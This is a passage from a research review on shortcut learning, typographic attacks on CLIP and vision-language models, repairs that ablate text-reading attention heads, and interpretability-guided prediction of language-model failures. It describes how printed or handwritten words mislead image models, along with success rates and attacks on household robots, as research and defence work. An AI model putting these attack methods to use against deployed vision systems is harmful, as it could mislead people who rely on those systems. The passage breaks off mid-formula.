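| Ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship → automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

The second-order method beat every baseline on all five pairs. Its lead is clear for dog to deer, because the three runs gave almost the same result (standard deviation 0.5). But it could be chance for bird to frog, where the standard deviations were 4.5 for the second-order method and 2.9 for the similar-words baseline.

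The absolute rates are low. Except for dog to deer, at most 8 of every 100 pictures fooled the model. The two-class setting probably also makes the task easier. If a picture shows a dog among several unrelated objects, a classifier with a thousand labels might name one of those objects instead of answering "deer". The process is also not fully automatic, because people had to remove unsuitable pictures.

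Gandelsman and colleagues give several reasons for the failures. The language model may leave out the true class, and the image generator may leave out important objects. A neuron that should respond to an added object may stay inactive because of something else in the picture. Their analysis also treats each neuron separately. But making the pictures requires no gradients or repeated queries to CLIP.

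### Does removing one shortcut strengthen another?

Researchers who find a shortcut can retrain the model to stop using it, but Li and colleagues warn that this can make the model rely more on other shortcuts.

Researchers built a dataset called UrbanCars to test how classifiers handle two shortcuts at once, the background and a nearby object. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country vehicles, such as trucks. Each vehicle stands in front of a city or country background, beside an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training set, the background and the object each match the vehicle 95% of the time, independently, so both match in 90.25% of pictures and neither does in 0.25%. The researchers measured how much accuracy a model loses when only the background is misleading, when only the object is, and when both are. They report that methods designed to remove shortcuts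 often reduced reliance on one and increased reliance on the other.

Their watermark tests on ImageNet gave a less clear result for a ResNet50 trained on pictures with altered textures, which researchers sometimes use to stop networks relying on texture. With the watermark present, this network's accuracy on cartons rose by 52 percentage points, compared with 40 for an ordinary ResNet50, which suggests that it relied on the watermark more. But its overall accuracy fell by only 17.3 points, compared with 26.7 for the ordinary network, and had started from a lower level.

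Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains when the trade-off happens, using a simplified linear model. The real object contributes an amount $s_c$ to the correct answer. Each shortcut $j$ adds $s_j$ if it agrees with the correct label and subtracts $s_j$ if it disagrees:

$$M=s_c+\sum_{j\ \text{agrees}}s_j-\sum_{j\ \text{disagrees}}s_j.$$

The model is right when $M$ is positive. Training the model on edited pictures in which a shortcut no longer predicts the label removes the shortcut's term from $M$.

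Suppose the object contributes 2, the background 2 and a watermark 3. When the background is helpful and the watermark misleading, $M=2+2-3=1$ and the model is right. Removing the background shortcut gives $M=2-3=-1$, so the model is wrong on the same picture. The watermark's influence hasn't changed, but the background no longer offsets it. In the worst case, when both are misleading, the removal raises $M$ from −3 to −1. Alavi proves that in this model, removing a shortcut can never lower accuracy on the worst group of pictures, although it can lower it on others. It is enough to remove shortcuts until the object outweighs those that remain.

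Experiments on real networks mostly supported this. Alavi trained a ResNet50 to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, with the background and a watermark as shortcuts. The first two columns below show the model's accuracy when only one of these shortcuts was misleading.

| Shortcut removed | Only watermark misleading | Only background misleading | Worst group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
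| Background | 93.5% | – | 93.4% |
| Watermark | – | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Both | – | – | 98.2% |

Removing either shortcut made the network worse at handling the other, by 3.8 and 5.7 percentage points, but it did better on its worst group each time. The side effect was much larger in a test with eight artificial shortcuts on pictures of cats and dogs. Removing four of the shortcuts lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only some of the other four were misleading.

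The theory also wrongly predicted no loss of accuracy on pictures whose only misleading shortcuts were ones that training had already removed. In a test with four shortcuts, accuracy on these pictures fell by 8.5 points. Alavi attributes the fall to pictures in which the animal itself was hard to recognise and the classifier had been relying on helpful shortcuts to get the right answer.

These repairs depend on edits that change the shortcut and leave the object unchanged. In the bird experiment, Alavi deliberately replaced the bird with one of the other class in 5% of the edited pictures but kept the original label. Accuracy on the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when the background was the only shortcut removed.

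### Finding shortcuts with generative models

Several papers from 2026 try to find shortcuts without a person inspecting the model. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps how concepts inside a vision transformer affect one another, then looks for concepts that the model relies on for a label but that rarely appear with the labeled object in a broader collection of photographs. It illustrates the method with shortcuts for "freight car" and "hummingbird".

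Other researchers generate counterfactual images by changing a picture just enough, in a way a person can describe, to change the model's answer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that if the generator changes the answer by strengthening a watermark while leaving the relevant feature unchanged, the model may be using the watermark as a shortcut. The explanation is clearest when only one concept changes, but a generator can easily change several at once.

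A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature will match one concept. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) builds on that research, using a learned dictionary to generate counterfactual images and then training the model on them to correct it. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) likewise splits a model's embeddings into separate components, so that an edit can change one concept at a time.

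Alavi uses one AI model to caption the pictures that the classifier got wrong or was unsure about, and those it got right with high confidence. A language model then guesses from the differences what affects the classifier, such as the background. The system edits pictures to test each guess, and keeps the guesses whose edits change the classifier's logits by more than irrelevant edits do. With simple irrelevant edits such as cropping, the test also confirmed 10 of 30 placebos, such as replacing a background with another of the same type. It confirmed none when placebos were used for comparison instead.

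On UrbanCars, the system correctly identified both the background and the object as shortcuts. An ordinary network classified 20.0% of the worst group correctly. Retraining raised this to 94.1% when the system could choose from a library of exact edits that included the right ones, but only to 72.0% when an image generator made the edits. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces where gender is a shortcut for predicting blond hair, the generated edits didn't help at all. Alavi blames the editing step more than the search for shortcuts. In the tests with known backgrounds, only 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed the automatic checks had really changed the type of background.

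## Why can a written word override what an image model sees?

CLIP can read text in images, so an attacker can sometimes mislead it by writing a word instead of searching for a misleading object. In a typographic attack, the picture contains text naming something it doesn't show, and the model labels the picture with that word. When a photograph of a meerkat had "iPod" printed across it eight times, one CLIP model gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

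Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) described the attack in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that the model was using text in pictures to classify them, and suggested attacking it through this weakness.

### Neurons that respond to a thing and its name

Goh and colleagues studied neurons near the output of CLIP's image encoder. Many responded to the same subject in photographs, drawings and written words, so they called them multimodal neurons. One responded to spiders, the word "spider" and Spider-Man. Another, the "finance neuron" in OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, responded to piggy banks and rows of dollar signs. Its activation alone doesn't show which is in the picture, and dollar signs printed over a dog led the model to label the dog a piggy bank.

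The researchers found some words for their attacks by inspecting neurons. This led them to "trash" for the label "waste container", "meow" for "Siamese cat" and dollar signs for "piggy bank". They found "pizza", "rifle" and "shark" by trying short ImageNet class names. They printed each word at the same eight positions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted an attack as successful when the target became the top label, unless the photograph already had that label.

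The most effective attacks succeeded 97% of the time and changed about 7% of the pixels. The table shows four others.

| Target label | Printed text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Waste container | trash | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | dollar signs | 7.0% | 36.4% |

Three of these four attacks came from inspecting neurons, yet one worked on nearly every photograph and another on about a third. If a neuron responds to a word, that word might work as an attack, but the neuron's response doesn't show how well. The classifier in this test was a linear layer trained on CLIP's image features, without CLIP's text encoder, so the weakness must lie in the image encoder.

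Noever and Noever (2021) tried many variations on single pictures in *Reading Isn't Believing*. The model classified an apple labelled "bee" as a bee with more than 98% confidence. It also answered "bee" when the label was "beetle", which was not among its possible answers. A small "bike" printed over a Model T car lowered the model's confidence without changing its answer. On a crossword puzzle already full of words, "meat loaf" had to be large before the model gave that answer. These examples suggest that the size of the text and the text around it matter, but they don't show how often each variation works.

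Text can also correct a mistake. CLIP labelled 87.37% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, and according to *Pixels still beat text*, adding a sticker with the right class name raised this to 100%. A small pixel perturbation could still change the answer, and it made CLIP confidently label a picture of a frog "automobile" even with "frog" written on it. So a written word strongly affects CLIP's answer, but other changes to the picture can outweigh it.

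### Why captions teach a model to read

CLIP learns from pictures and captions collected from the internet. Training adjusts the image encoder and the text encoder together so that each picture's embedding is closer to the embedding of its own caption than to those of other captions. Anything in the picture that helps with this matching can lower the loss, including the name on a shop sign if the caption repeats it. The loss doesn't depend on whether the match came from the object or from the writing, so training does little to make the network represent the two separately.

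Goh and colleagues offer a related explanation for the multimodal neurons. Models trained on text tend to learn broad topics, such as finance or a particular country. For pictures and captions to match, either the text encoder must lose these topics or the image encoder must learn visual versions of them. A visual feature for a topic can reasonably respond to objects, drawings and words related to it.

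The researchers' tests with other languages fit this account. CLIP's developers had filtered its training data to English, and its neurons responded to some words in other languages written in the Latin alphabet. The model could recognise scripts such as Arabic and Chinese, but the researchers found no case where it connected a word in these scripts to its meaning.

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested the role of training data on a larger scale in *SCAM*. They took 1,162 photographs of objects next to sticky notes with unrelated handwritten words, and had each model choose between the object and the word. As a control, they covered the writing with the note's colour but left the note in the picture. Across 99 CLIP-type models, the handwriting lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average.

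The ViT-L-14 architecture reached about 99% accuracy on the control pictures whether it was trained on OpenAI's data or on a public collection called CommonPool. With the handwriting visible, the OpenAI version fell to 40.1% and the CommonPool version to 74.7%. Guessing would give 50%, so the OpenAI version chose the written word more often than the correct answer. For a smaller architecture, accuracy under attack ranged from 68.4% to 91.8% across ten training datasets. The datasets differ in both size and filtering, so these results don't identify what in the data causes the weakness.

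### Where the reading happens

Multimodal neurons respond to both a written word and the object it names, but this doesn't explain how information about the word reaches them. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) traces that route in five CLIP image encoders, ranging in size from ViT-B to ViT-bigG. All five are transformers built like ViT-B-32, and each has a class token, an extra vector that becomes the image's embedding.

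The researchers printed a wrong class name at a random place on each picture in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that test whether a piece of information is easy to read off a network's activations. At every layer, one probe predicted the object from the class token and another predicted the printed word.

The object probe improved gradually across the layers. The word probe did poorly in the early layers, then improved abruptly in the second half of the network. By the last layer, it was more than 99% accurate in every model. Within each layer, the attention heads raised the accuracy of both probes, while the parts that process each position separately tended to lower it. The researchers therefore looked for the heads that copy text into the class token.

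They printed text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs that originally contained very little, so that they knew which squares held it. For each head $h$ they calculated

$$T_h=\sum_x\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{text}}A_{h,i}(x)}{\sum_i A_{h,i}(x)},$$

where $A_{h,i}(x)$ is the attention that the class token gives to square $i$ of picture $x$ through that head. Each picture contributes the share of the head's attention that falls on the text. If the text fills two rows of a grid of 14 by 14 squares, a head that spreads its attention evenly has a share of one seventh. In ViT-B, most heads showed no preference for the text, but a few scored more than two standard deviations above the average. All of these were in the second half of the network, and the word probe's accuracy rose sharply only after them.

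The top-scoring head in ViT-B also responded to text that was already in the original pictures. It generally gave more attention to the squares of attacked pictures than to those of the originals, but a separate group of originals also received high attention. When the researchers inspected this group, they found watermarks and copyright tags.

### Testing and removing the heads

A probe can find information that the model never uses, and a head can attend to text without affecting the answer. To select heads that do affect it, Hufe and colleagues ranked the heads by score and tried ablating them one at a time. They ablated a head by setting what it adds to the class token to zero, while leaving its effect on the squares unchanged.

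Suppose a model gets 75.0% of clean pictures and 47.0% of attacked ones right. Ablating the top head changes these figures to 74.9% and 50.0%, so that head stays off. Ablating the next head as well lowers accuracy on attacked pictures to 49.8%, so the procedure turns that head back on and skips it. Ablating a third head raises accuracy on attacked pictures to 52.0% but lowers clean accuracy to 73.9%, which is more than one percentage point below the original model, so the procedure stops without removing that head. It would also stop after ten skips in a row.

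The resulting circuits were small, containing 8 of the 144 heads in ViT-B (5.6%), 29 of 288 in ViT-L (10.1%) and 26 of 576 in ViT-bigG (4.5%).

The researchers then tested whether the attention of these heads causes the errors. They fixed the share of attention that the class token gives to itself at a chosen value $\alpha$, and scaled its attention to the squares so that it added up to $1-\alpha$:

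$$A'_{\text{class}}=\alpha,\qquad A'_i=(1-\alpha)\frac{A_i}{\sum_j A_j}.$$

If a head gives 0.2 to the class token, 0.6 to the text and 0.2 to the rest of the picture, setting $\alpha=0.8$ reduces the text's share to 0.15 and the rest to 0.05. Raising $\alpha$ in the circuit's heads weakened the attack, and lowering it strengthened the attack. This is better evidence than the probes because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the effect changed with it. But raising $\alpha$ reduces attention to the whole picture, not just the text, so the test relies on the earlier finding that these heads attend mainly to text.

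Ablating the circuits raised accuracy on attacked ImageNet-100 pictures by 16.7 to 22.1 percentage points, depending on the model. ViT-G gained the most, rising from 46.7% to 68.8%. On clean ImageNet-100 pictures, no model lost more than 0.7 points, and ViT-B gained 0.6. Losses were occasionally larger on other clean datasets. For example, ViT-L lost 1.7 points on aircraft types.

The repair also worked on handwritten attacks that were not used to choose the heads. On RTA-100, a set of 1,000 such pictures, the gains were between 11.9 and 16.6 points.

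Printed text lowered the accuracy of a CLIP model specialised for skin lesions from 84.1% to 62.1% on one melanoma dataset, and ablating a circuit restored it to 81.4%. The repair worked less well on HAM10k, a dataset with seven diagnoses, where printed text lowered accuracy from 35.7% to 19.5% and ablation raised it only to 24.4%.

Hufe and colleagues' results show that the repair resists ordinary typographic attacks, but they didn't test an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the repair. They argue that one isn't feasible because gradients can't adjust printed text. But an attacker doesn't need gradients. Goh and colleagues found effective words by trying class names in turn. Hufe and colleagues also acknowledge that someone might design pictures to attract more attention from the circuit's heads.

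### Other ways to locate the weakness

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) removed the information about text after it had reached the end of the network. They trained a sparse autoencoder to express the activations of ViT-B-32 as combinations of 49,152 features. They selected features that were more active on pictures with printed words than on the same pictures without them, then added features with similar directions. This gave 495 features, about 1% of the total. Setting them to zero lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

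They tested this on RTA-100 and two smaller sets of attacked pictures, PAINT and Disentangling. Accuracy rose from 66% to 72% on RTA-100, from 63% to 67% on PAINT and from 54% to 79% on Disentangling. An earlier repair, Defense-Prefix, reached 73%, 66% and 83% on the same three sets. The autoencoder's one-point lead on PAINT amounts to about one picture, since that set has only 110. Defense-Prefix learns an extra token that goes before each class name in the text encoder, and it leaves the image encoder unchanged. The two repairs act on different halves of CLIP, and together they reached 73%, 67% and 88%.

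Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, returned to attention heads but ranked them differently. A head's attention shows where it looks, but not what it copies from there. They therefore drew random directions $u$ in the space of each head's output and scored every square $j$ by

$$A_j\,\big(V_j(u)-F(u)\big).$$

$A_j$ is the attention to square $j$, $V_j(u)$ is how much of direction $u$ that square would contribute, and $F(u)$ is the attention-weighted average of $V$ over all squares. Suppose a head splits its attention equally between a text square with $V=2$ and an object square with $V=0$. Then $F=1$, the text square scores $0.5\times(2-1)=0.5$, and the object square scores −0.5. The method keeps only positive scores and rates the head by comparing the average score on text squares with the average elsewhere.

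Most random directions don't match any concept, but the space of one head is small enough that some of them line up with the text. The method averages over many directions and selects heads whose ratings stand out within their layer. It needs pictures with text in known places but no class labels, and selecting the heads took less than a minute for each model. The researchers then set $\alpha=1$ in those heads, which stopped the class token from taking anything from the picture through them.

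The table compares average accuracy over the same five sizes of CLIP model. The Dyslexify figures are those that Hufe and colleagues published.

| Repair | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Clean ImageNet-100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 55.1% | 51.3% | 54.8% | 81.5% |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 81.4% |
| Dyslexify | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% | 81.0% |
| Concept localisation | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% | 81.0% |

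Concept localisation had the best average on every attacked set, but it wasn't the best method for every model. With ViT-L, it scored 68.9% on PAINT, while Dyslexify scored 76.4%.

In ViT-H, the weakness is concentrated in a few heads. Changing 15 heads raised accuracy on RTA-100 from 53.4% to 76.3%, and changing only the four that stood out most produced more than half of that gain, raising accuracy to 66.5%. Dyslexify had removed 24 heads from a model of this size and reached 68.3%. The choice of heads therefore seems to matter more than the number, although the two methods also disabled the heads in slightly different ways.

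### What a model loses when it can't read

These repairs weaken a model's ability to read, which some users need. A model that has to identify a medicine from its packaging, or tell one road sign from another, may depend on the text. Hufe and colleagues measured the loss by having each model match pictures of single words to a short list of candidates. Accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% for ViT-B and from 74.8% to 54.5% for ViT-bigG. They recommend their "dyslexic" models only where the risk from misleading text outweighs the value of reading.

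Recognising the animals and objects in ImageNet-100 rarely requires reading, so a model can lose some of its ability to read with little effect on its clean accuracy. Joseph and colleagues, and Liu, Ye and colleagues, both report small drops in accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures, but these are weak evidence of how well their repaired models can read.

Hufe and colleagues tested a simpler defence that used a separate program to find and blur text in each picture before CLIP received it. On attacked ImageNet-100 pictures, blurring gave higher accuracy than Dyslexify for all five models, by between 1.7 and 10.8 percentage points, and it changed clean accuracy by less than 0.3 points. Blurring has to run on every picture, while ablation is a one-time change to the model. But a system that blurs text can keep the original picture and an unmodified model for tasks that require reading. Someone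 who only wants protection would probably choose blurring, so finding the heads is mainly useful for explaining the weakness.

### Models that combine CLIP with a language model

Many vision-language models pass the output of a CLIP-type encoder to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. Westerhoff and colleagues tested several such models on their sticky-note photographs, asking each to choose between the object and the written word.

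| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---:|---:|
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The LLaVA models are the most informative because they all use the same image encoder, an OpenAI CLIP model that chose the right object only 33.9% of the time on its own. With the largest language model attached, accuracy reached 84.9%. The encoder's output must therefore contain enough information to identify the object, and a larger language model makes better use of it. CLIP on its own picks the label closest to the image's embedding, so it can't separate what an object is from what is written next to it.

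These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures don't describe the strongest models of late 2026. The test was also fairly easy, with only two possible answers and one unrelated word on a note. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of typographic attacks on household robots, describes a harder test called SceneTAP, in which a language model plans text that looks natural in the scene. SceneTAP misled leading vision-language models even in physical settings.

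The repairs have helped these larger models much less than they helped CLIP. Liu, Ye and colleagues applied concept localisation to seven versions of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3, and tested them with questions about pictures that contained misleading text. Average accuracy ranged from 44.4% to 70.1% without the repair. The repair added between 0.01 and 1.7 percentage points, and it had almost no effect on InternVL3.5. One likely reason is that these models pass the vectors for all the squares to the language model, so the vectors for squares that contain text can still carry the word after the selected heads are turned off.

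## Can knowing how a language model works predict which inputs break it?

Researchers already knew that printed words misled CLIP when they traced its ability to read to a few attention heads. A harder test of understanding is to first explain how a model does a task, then use the explanation to write inputs on which the model should fail. Several groups have tried this with language models on ordinary tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Some started from a guess about the model's habits, and others started from an account of what particular heads and neurons compute.

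### Guessing a model's rules from its training data

In natural language inference, a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis (implies that it is true), contradicts it, or does neither. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models scored well on this task without working out what the sentences meant. Without looking inside the models, they guessed three faulty rules that a model might follow and, for each rule, wrote sentences on which it gives the wrong answer.

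| A premise entails any hypothesis that… | Premise | Hypothesis the rule wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

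The guess was reasonable because the rules usually work on MNLI, a standard training set of about 393,000 sentence pairs. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs that supported the word-overlap rule and only 261 that contradicted it. Even those 261 might not keep a model from learning the rule. In 133 of them, the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn a separate rule for negation and use the overlap rule for everything else.

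The researchers then generated a test set of 30,000 new pairs from templates, called HANS. Each rule was right for half of its pairs and wrong for the rest. They used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the relevant constructions in MNLI, so that unfamiliar grammar couldn't explain a failure.

BERT, a leading language model at the time, scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. On HANS, it scored between 95% and 99% on pairs where the rules gave the right answer. On pairs where they failed, it scored 16% for word overlap, 4% for unbroken stretches and 16% for grammatical units, while random guessing would score 50%. Three older kinds of model scored between 1% and 11% on these pairs.

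Difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern. Crowd workers found HANS harder than MNLI and labeled 76% of its examples correctly, but they did about equally well whether or not the premise entailed the hypothesis. Still, BERT didn't follow the rules exactly. Its accuracy was 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, but 39% when the premise joined two people with "and" and the hypothesis made one act on the other.

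McCoy and colleagues blame the training data more than the model, since other tests had shown that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects. They added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training set, and BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 100% without lowering its accuracy on MNLI.

That score could mean that BERT had learned only the templates, so they repeated the experiment with some kinds of sentence left out of the extra training. One version included passive sentences that did not entail the hypothesis but none that did. BERT's accuracy on passives that did entail it fell from 100% to 0%, probably because it had learned to answer "no" to every passive. On a separate set of comparisons between animals, the full extra training raised accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

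HANS remained difficult for later models trained on similar data. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), the ordinary fine-tuned models answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS pairs, although that is the right answer for only half. Adding a formal description of each sentence's meaning to the text biased the models towards "non-entailment" instead.

Larger models also do surprisingly well with incomplete sentences. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted all the nouns or all the verbs from inference questions and measured how much of its advantage over guessing each model kept. On MNLI, GPT-4o kept 56% without nouns and 71% without verbs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49% and 64%, and Mistral Large 3 kept 36% and 50%. The remaining words may give away the answer, or the models may have memorised test questions from their training data. Deleting words shows that a model doesn't need the whole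 sentence to beat guessing, but unlike the HANS rules, it doesn't predict which complete sentences the model will get wrong.

### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

A model might also associate a sentence's grammatical pattern with a topic. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". The second question is nonsense, but it has the same parts of speech in the same order.

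To test this under controlled conditions, they fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 examples built from facts in Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own grammatical pattern, and the wording gave no other clue to the kind of fact. They tested the models on rewordings of each fact's own template and of templates from other domains, or subject areas. The table shows the results for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

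| Change to the template | Own domain | Another domain |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 84% | 50% |

Using another domain's template cut accuracy by more than half, although the template still asked for the same fact. Replacing words with their opposites barely changed accuracy. The model therefore relied heavily on something other than the template's meaning. But the sequence of parts of speech wasn't enough on its own, because random words in the same sequence reduced accuracy to 13%. The "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" example isn't typical of this experiment.

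Shaib and colleagues had put the link between pattern and subject into the training data themselves, so they also looked for it in models they hadn't trained. They took questions and templates from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions. They counted a template as in-domain for a question if the model answered correctly with it, and as cross-domain if the model answered incorrectly. They then reworded both kinds of template.

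When Shaib and colleagues replaced words with synonyms in a task on the sentiment of short messages, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% in-domain and 48% cross-domain, and GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%. This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment, because sorting templates by whether the model had already succeeded with them would produce a gap for any model sensitive to wording, whatever the cause. They also acknowledge that they can't confirm whether GPT-4o trained on FlanV2, and they didn't test reasoning models.

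Knowing exactly which shortcut a model uses doesn't guarantee that anyone can fix it. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to choose among five diagnoses for synthetic medical cases. Some cases included an early suggestion, which was right 70% of the time in training but always wrong in the test. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy was 65.8% without a suggestion and 37.0% with a misleading one.

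Their repair states the intended rule during training, telling the model to treat suggestions as hypotheses, not evidence. It also states the misleading rule and discourages the model from reaching the right answer under that rule. This raised accuracy with misleading suggestions to 45.2%, but accuracy without them was 68.2%, so most of the gap remained.

### Predicting a failure from a circuit

Unlike the HANS rules, which describe what a model appears to do, a circuit describes which of the model's components do it. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the person who receives the drink.

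To find the components involved, they ran the model on this kind of sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. They then took one attention head's output from the second run and put it into the first, but only along the direct route from that head to another chosen part of the model. If "Mary" lost much of its lead over "John", that route mattered. They started at the model's output and worked backwards, which gave them a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads. Its main parts work in three steps:

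1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before and pass on the position of the earlier mention.
2. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, it should have trouble when both names are repeated. The researchers therefore added a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to". The right answer was still "Mary". As a control, they put "John" in the added sentence instead.

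| Prompt | Wrong name scores higher | Average lead of the right name, in logits | Probability of the right name |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 0.7% | 3.55 | 49% |
| Extra mention of the giver | 0.4% | 3.64 | 59% |
| Extra mention of the receiver | 23.4% | 1.23 | 36% |

A lead of 3.55 logits makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, while a lead of 1.23 makes it about 3.4 times as probable. The control, which adds the same kind of sentence and changes only the name, shows that adding a sentence did no harm in itself. The model made many more mistakes only when the extra sentence repeated the name that must appear only once for the circuit to work.

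However, the three steps can't be the whole explanation. If they were, the model would have no name to copy when both names are duplicated, but it still preferred the right name in more than three quarters of these prompts. Wang and colleagues saw that the heads in the second step also attended to the second "Mary", which their analysis hadn't covered. They concede that someone could have found such simple prompts without knowing the circuit.

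Their other tests also revealed gaps in the explanation. The circuit alone reproduced 87% of the right name's lead over the wrong one. But when they switched off the name-mover heads, other heads took over the copying and the lead fell by only 5%. They also searched for and found combinations of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. So an incomplete explanation of a circuit can still correctly predict which kind of input will cause errors.

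Duplicate names are probably one of several reasons for errors on this task. Wang and colleagues counted an error only when the wrong name scored higher than the right one. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) starts from GPT-2 Small's mistakes on ordinary prompts and looks for features in its activations that are associated with failure. In that study, the model completed 79.7% of the prompts correctly.

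### Searching first and explaining afterwards

In their acronym study, García-Carrasco and colleagues also began with a circuit in GPT-2 Small, but didn't use it to predict the failures. A typical prompt was "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", which the model should complete with "O".

They located the circuit by activation patching. For each prompt, they ran the model again with a different third word, then copied one head's output from that run into the original run. If the right letter lost much of its lead, the head was carrying information about the third word. Heads 10.10, 8.11 and 9.9 stood out (the first number gives the layer, the second the head within it). Further tests suggested that these heads attend to the third word and copy its capital letter. Two of them are also in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, where 9.9 is a name mover and 10.10 takes over when the name movers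 are turned off.

None of this showed which acronyms the model would get wrong. To find out, the researchers used the embedding-space search described earlier and let it change only the third word, whose first letter is always the right answer. They collected 1,000 failures and compared the third words with those in the original data. Words beginning with A were about six times more common among the failures, and words beginning with S about three times more common.

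They then returned to the circuit to find the source of the errors. If $h$ is a head's output and $W_U[k]$ is the vector that the model uses to compute the logit of letter $k$, the head's direct contribution to that logit is approximately

$$W_U[k]\cdot h.$$

The head raises the letter's score if the value is positive and lowers it if the value is negative. On the failures with A, all three heads favoured a wrong letter over the right one, head 10.10 by far the most. The researchers calculated head 10.10's contribution to every capital letter and found that it consistently favoured Q. They found the same for S.

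So a generic search found the failures, and the circuit then helped to locate the fault by reducing the number of heads to examine from 144 to three. But the search results don't give the model's actual error rate for each letter, since the search may reach some words more easily than others. The researchers could have tried every candidate, because only one word could change and it had to be a single-token noun. The calculation also shows only what head 10.10 adds to the score. To learn whether the head causes the errors, they would have to switch it off and see whether the model then gets the acronyms right. Why the head favours Q remains unexplained.

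An attack can use a model's internals without diagnosing a weakness. Dhole (2025), in *Adversarial Lens*, took replacement words from the intermediate layers of Llama 3.1 8B. A small trained layer converts the activations at each stage into a guess at the next token. Dhole put some of these guesses into written arguments, then had the same model judge the quality of the arguments.

The model's accuracy fell from 42% to 34% before fine-tuning, and from 60% to 57% after it. The larger drop is about six of the 75 test examples. Some replacements raised accuracy, and others damaged the grammar. Dhole doesn't compare these words with random replacements, so the drop may have little to do with where the words came from.

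### Why repeating a word can derail a model

A language model asked to repeat one word many times may do so for a while and then drift into unrelated text. Common words can cause this, so the fault differs from the odd behaviour triggered by under-trained tokens, which a model has hardly seen in training. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced the drift to a mechanism that normally helps a model write fluently.

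In many language models, attention heads give a large share of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. Researchers call this token an attention sink. Each head's attention weights must add up to 1, and the sink seems to absorb attention that the head doesn't need elsewhere.

In LLaMA-2, a sink forms in two stages. The first attention layer marks the opening token. One or two neurons in an early layer then respond by adding very large values to the token's hidden state, the list of numbers the model carries from layer to layer for that token. Later layers then give the token a lot of attention.

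#### How repetition imitates the start of a text

The first layer can recognise the opening token because each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. In LLaMA-2, heads in this layer prefer to attend to other tokens, but the opening token has only itself. Leaving out a final transformation, a head's output for token $i$ is

$$y_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{i,j}\,v_j,$$

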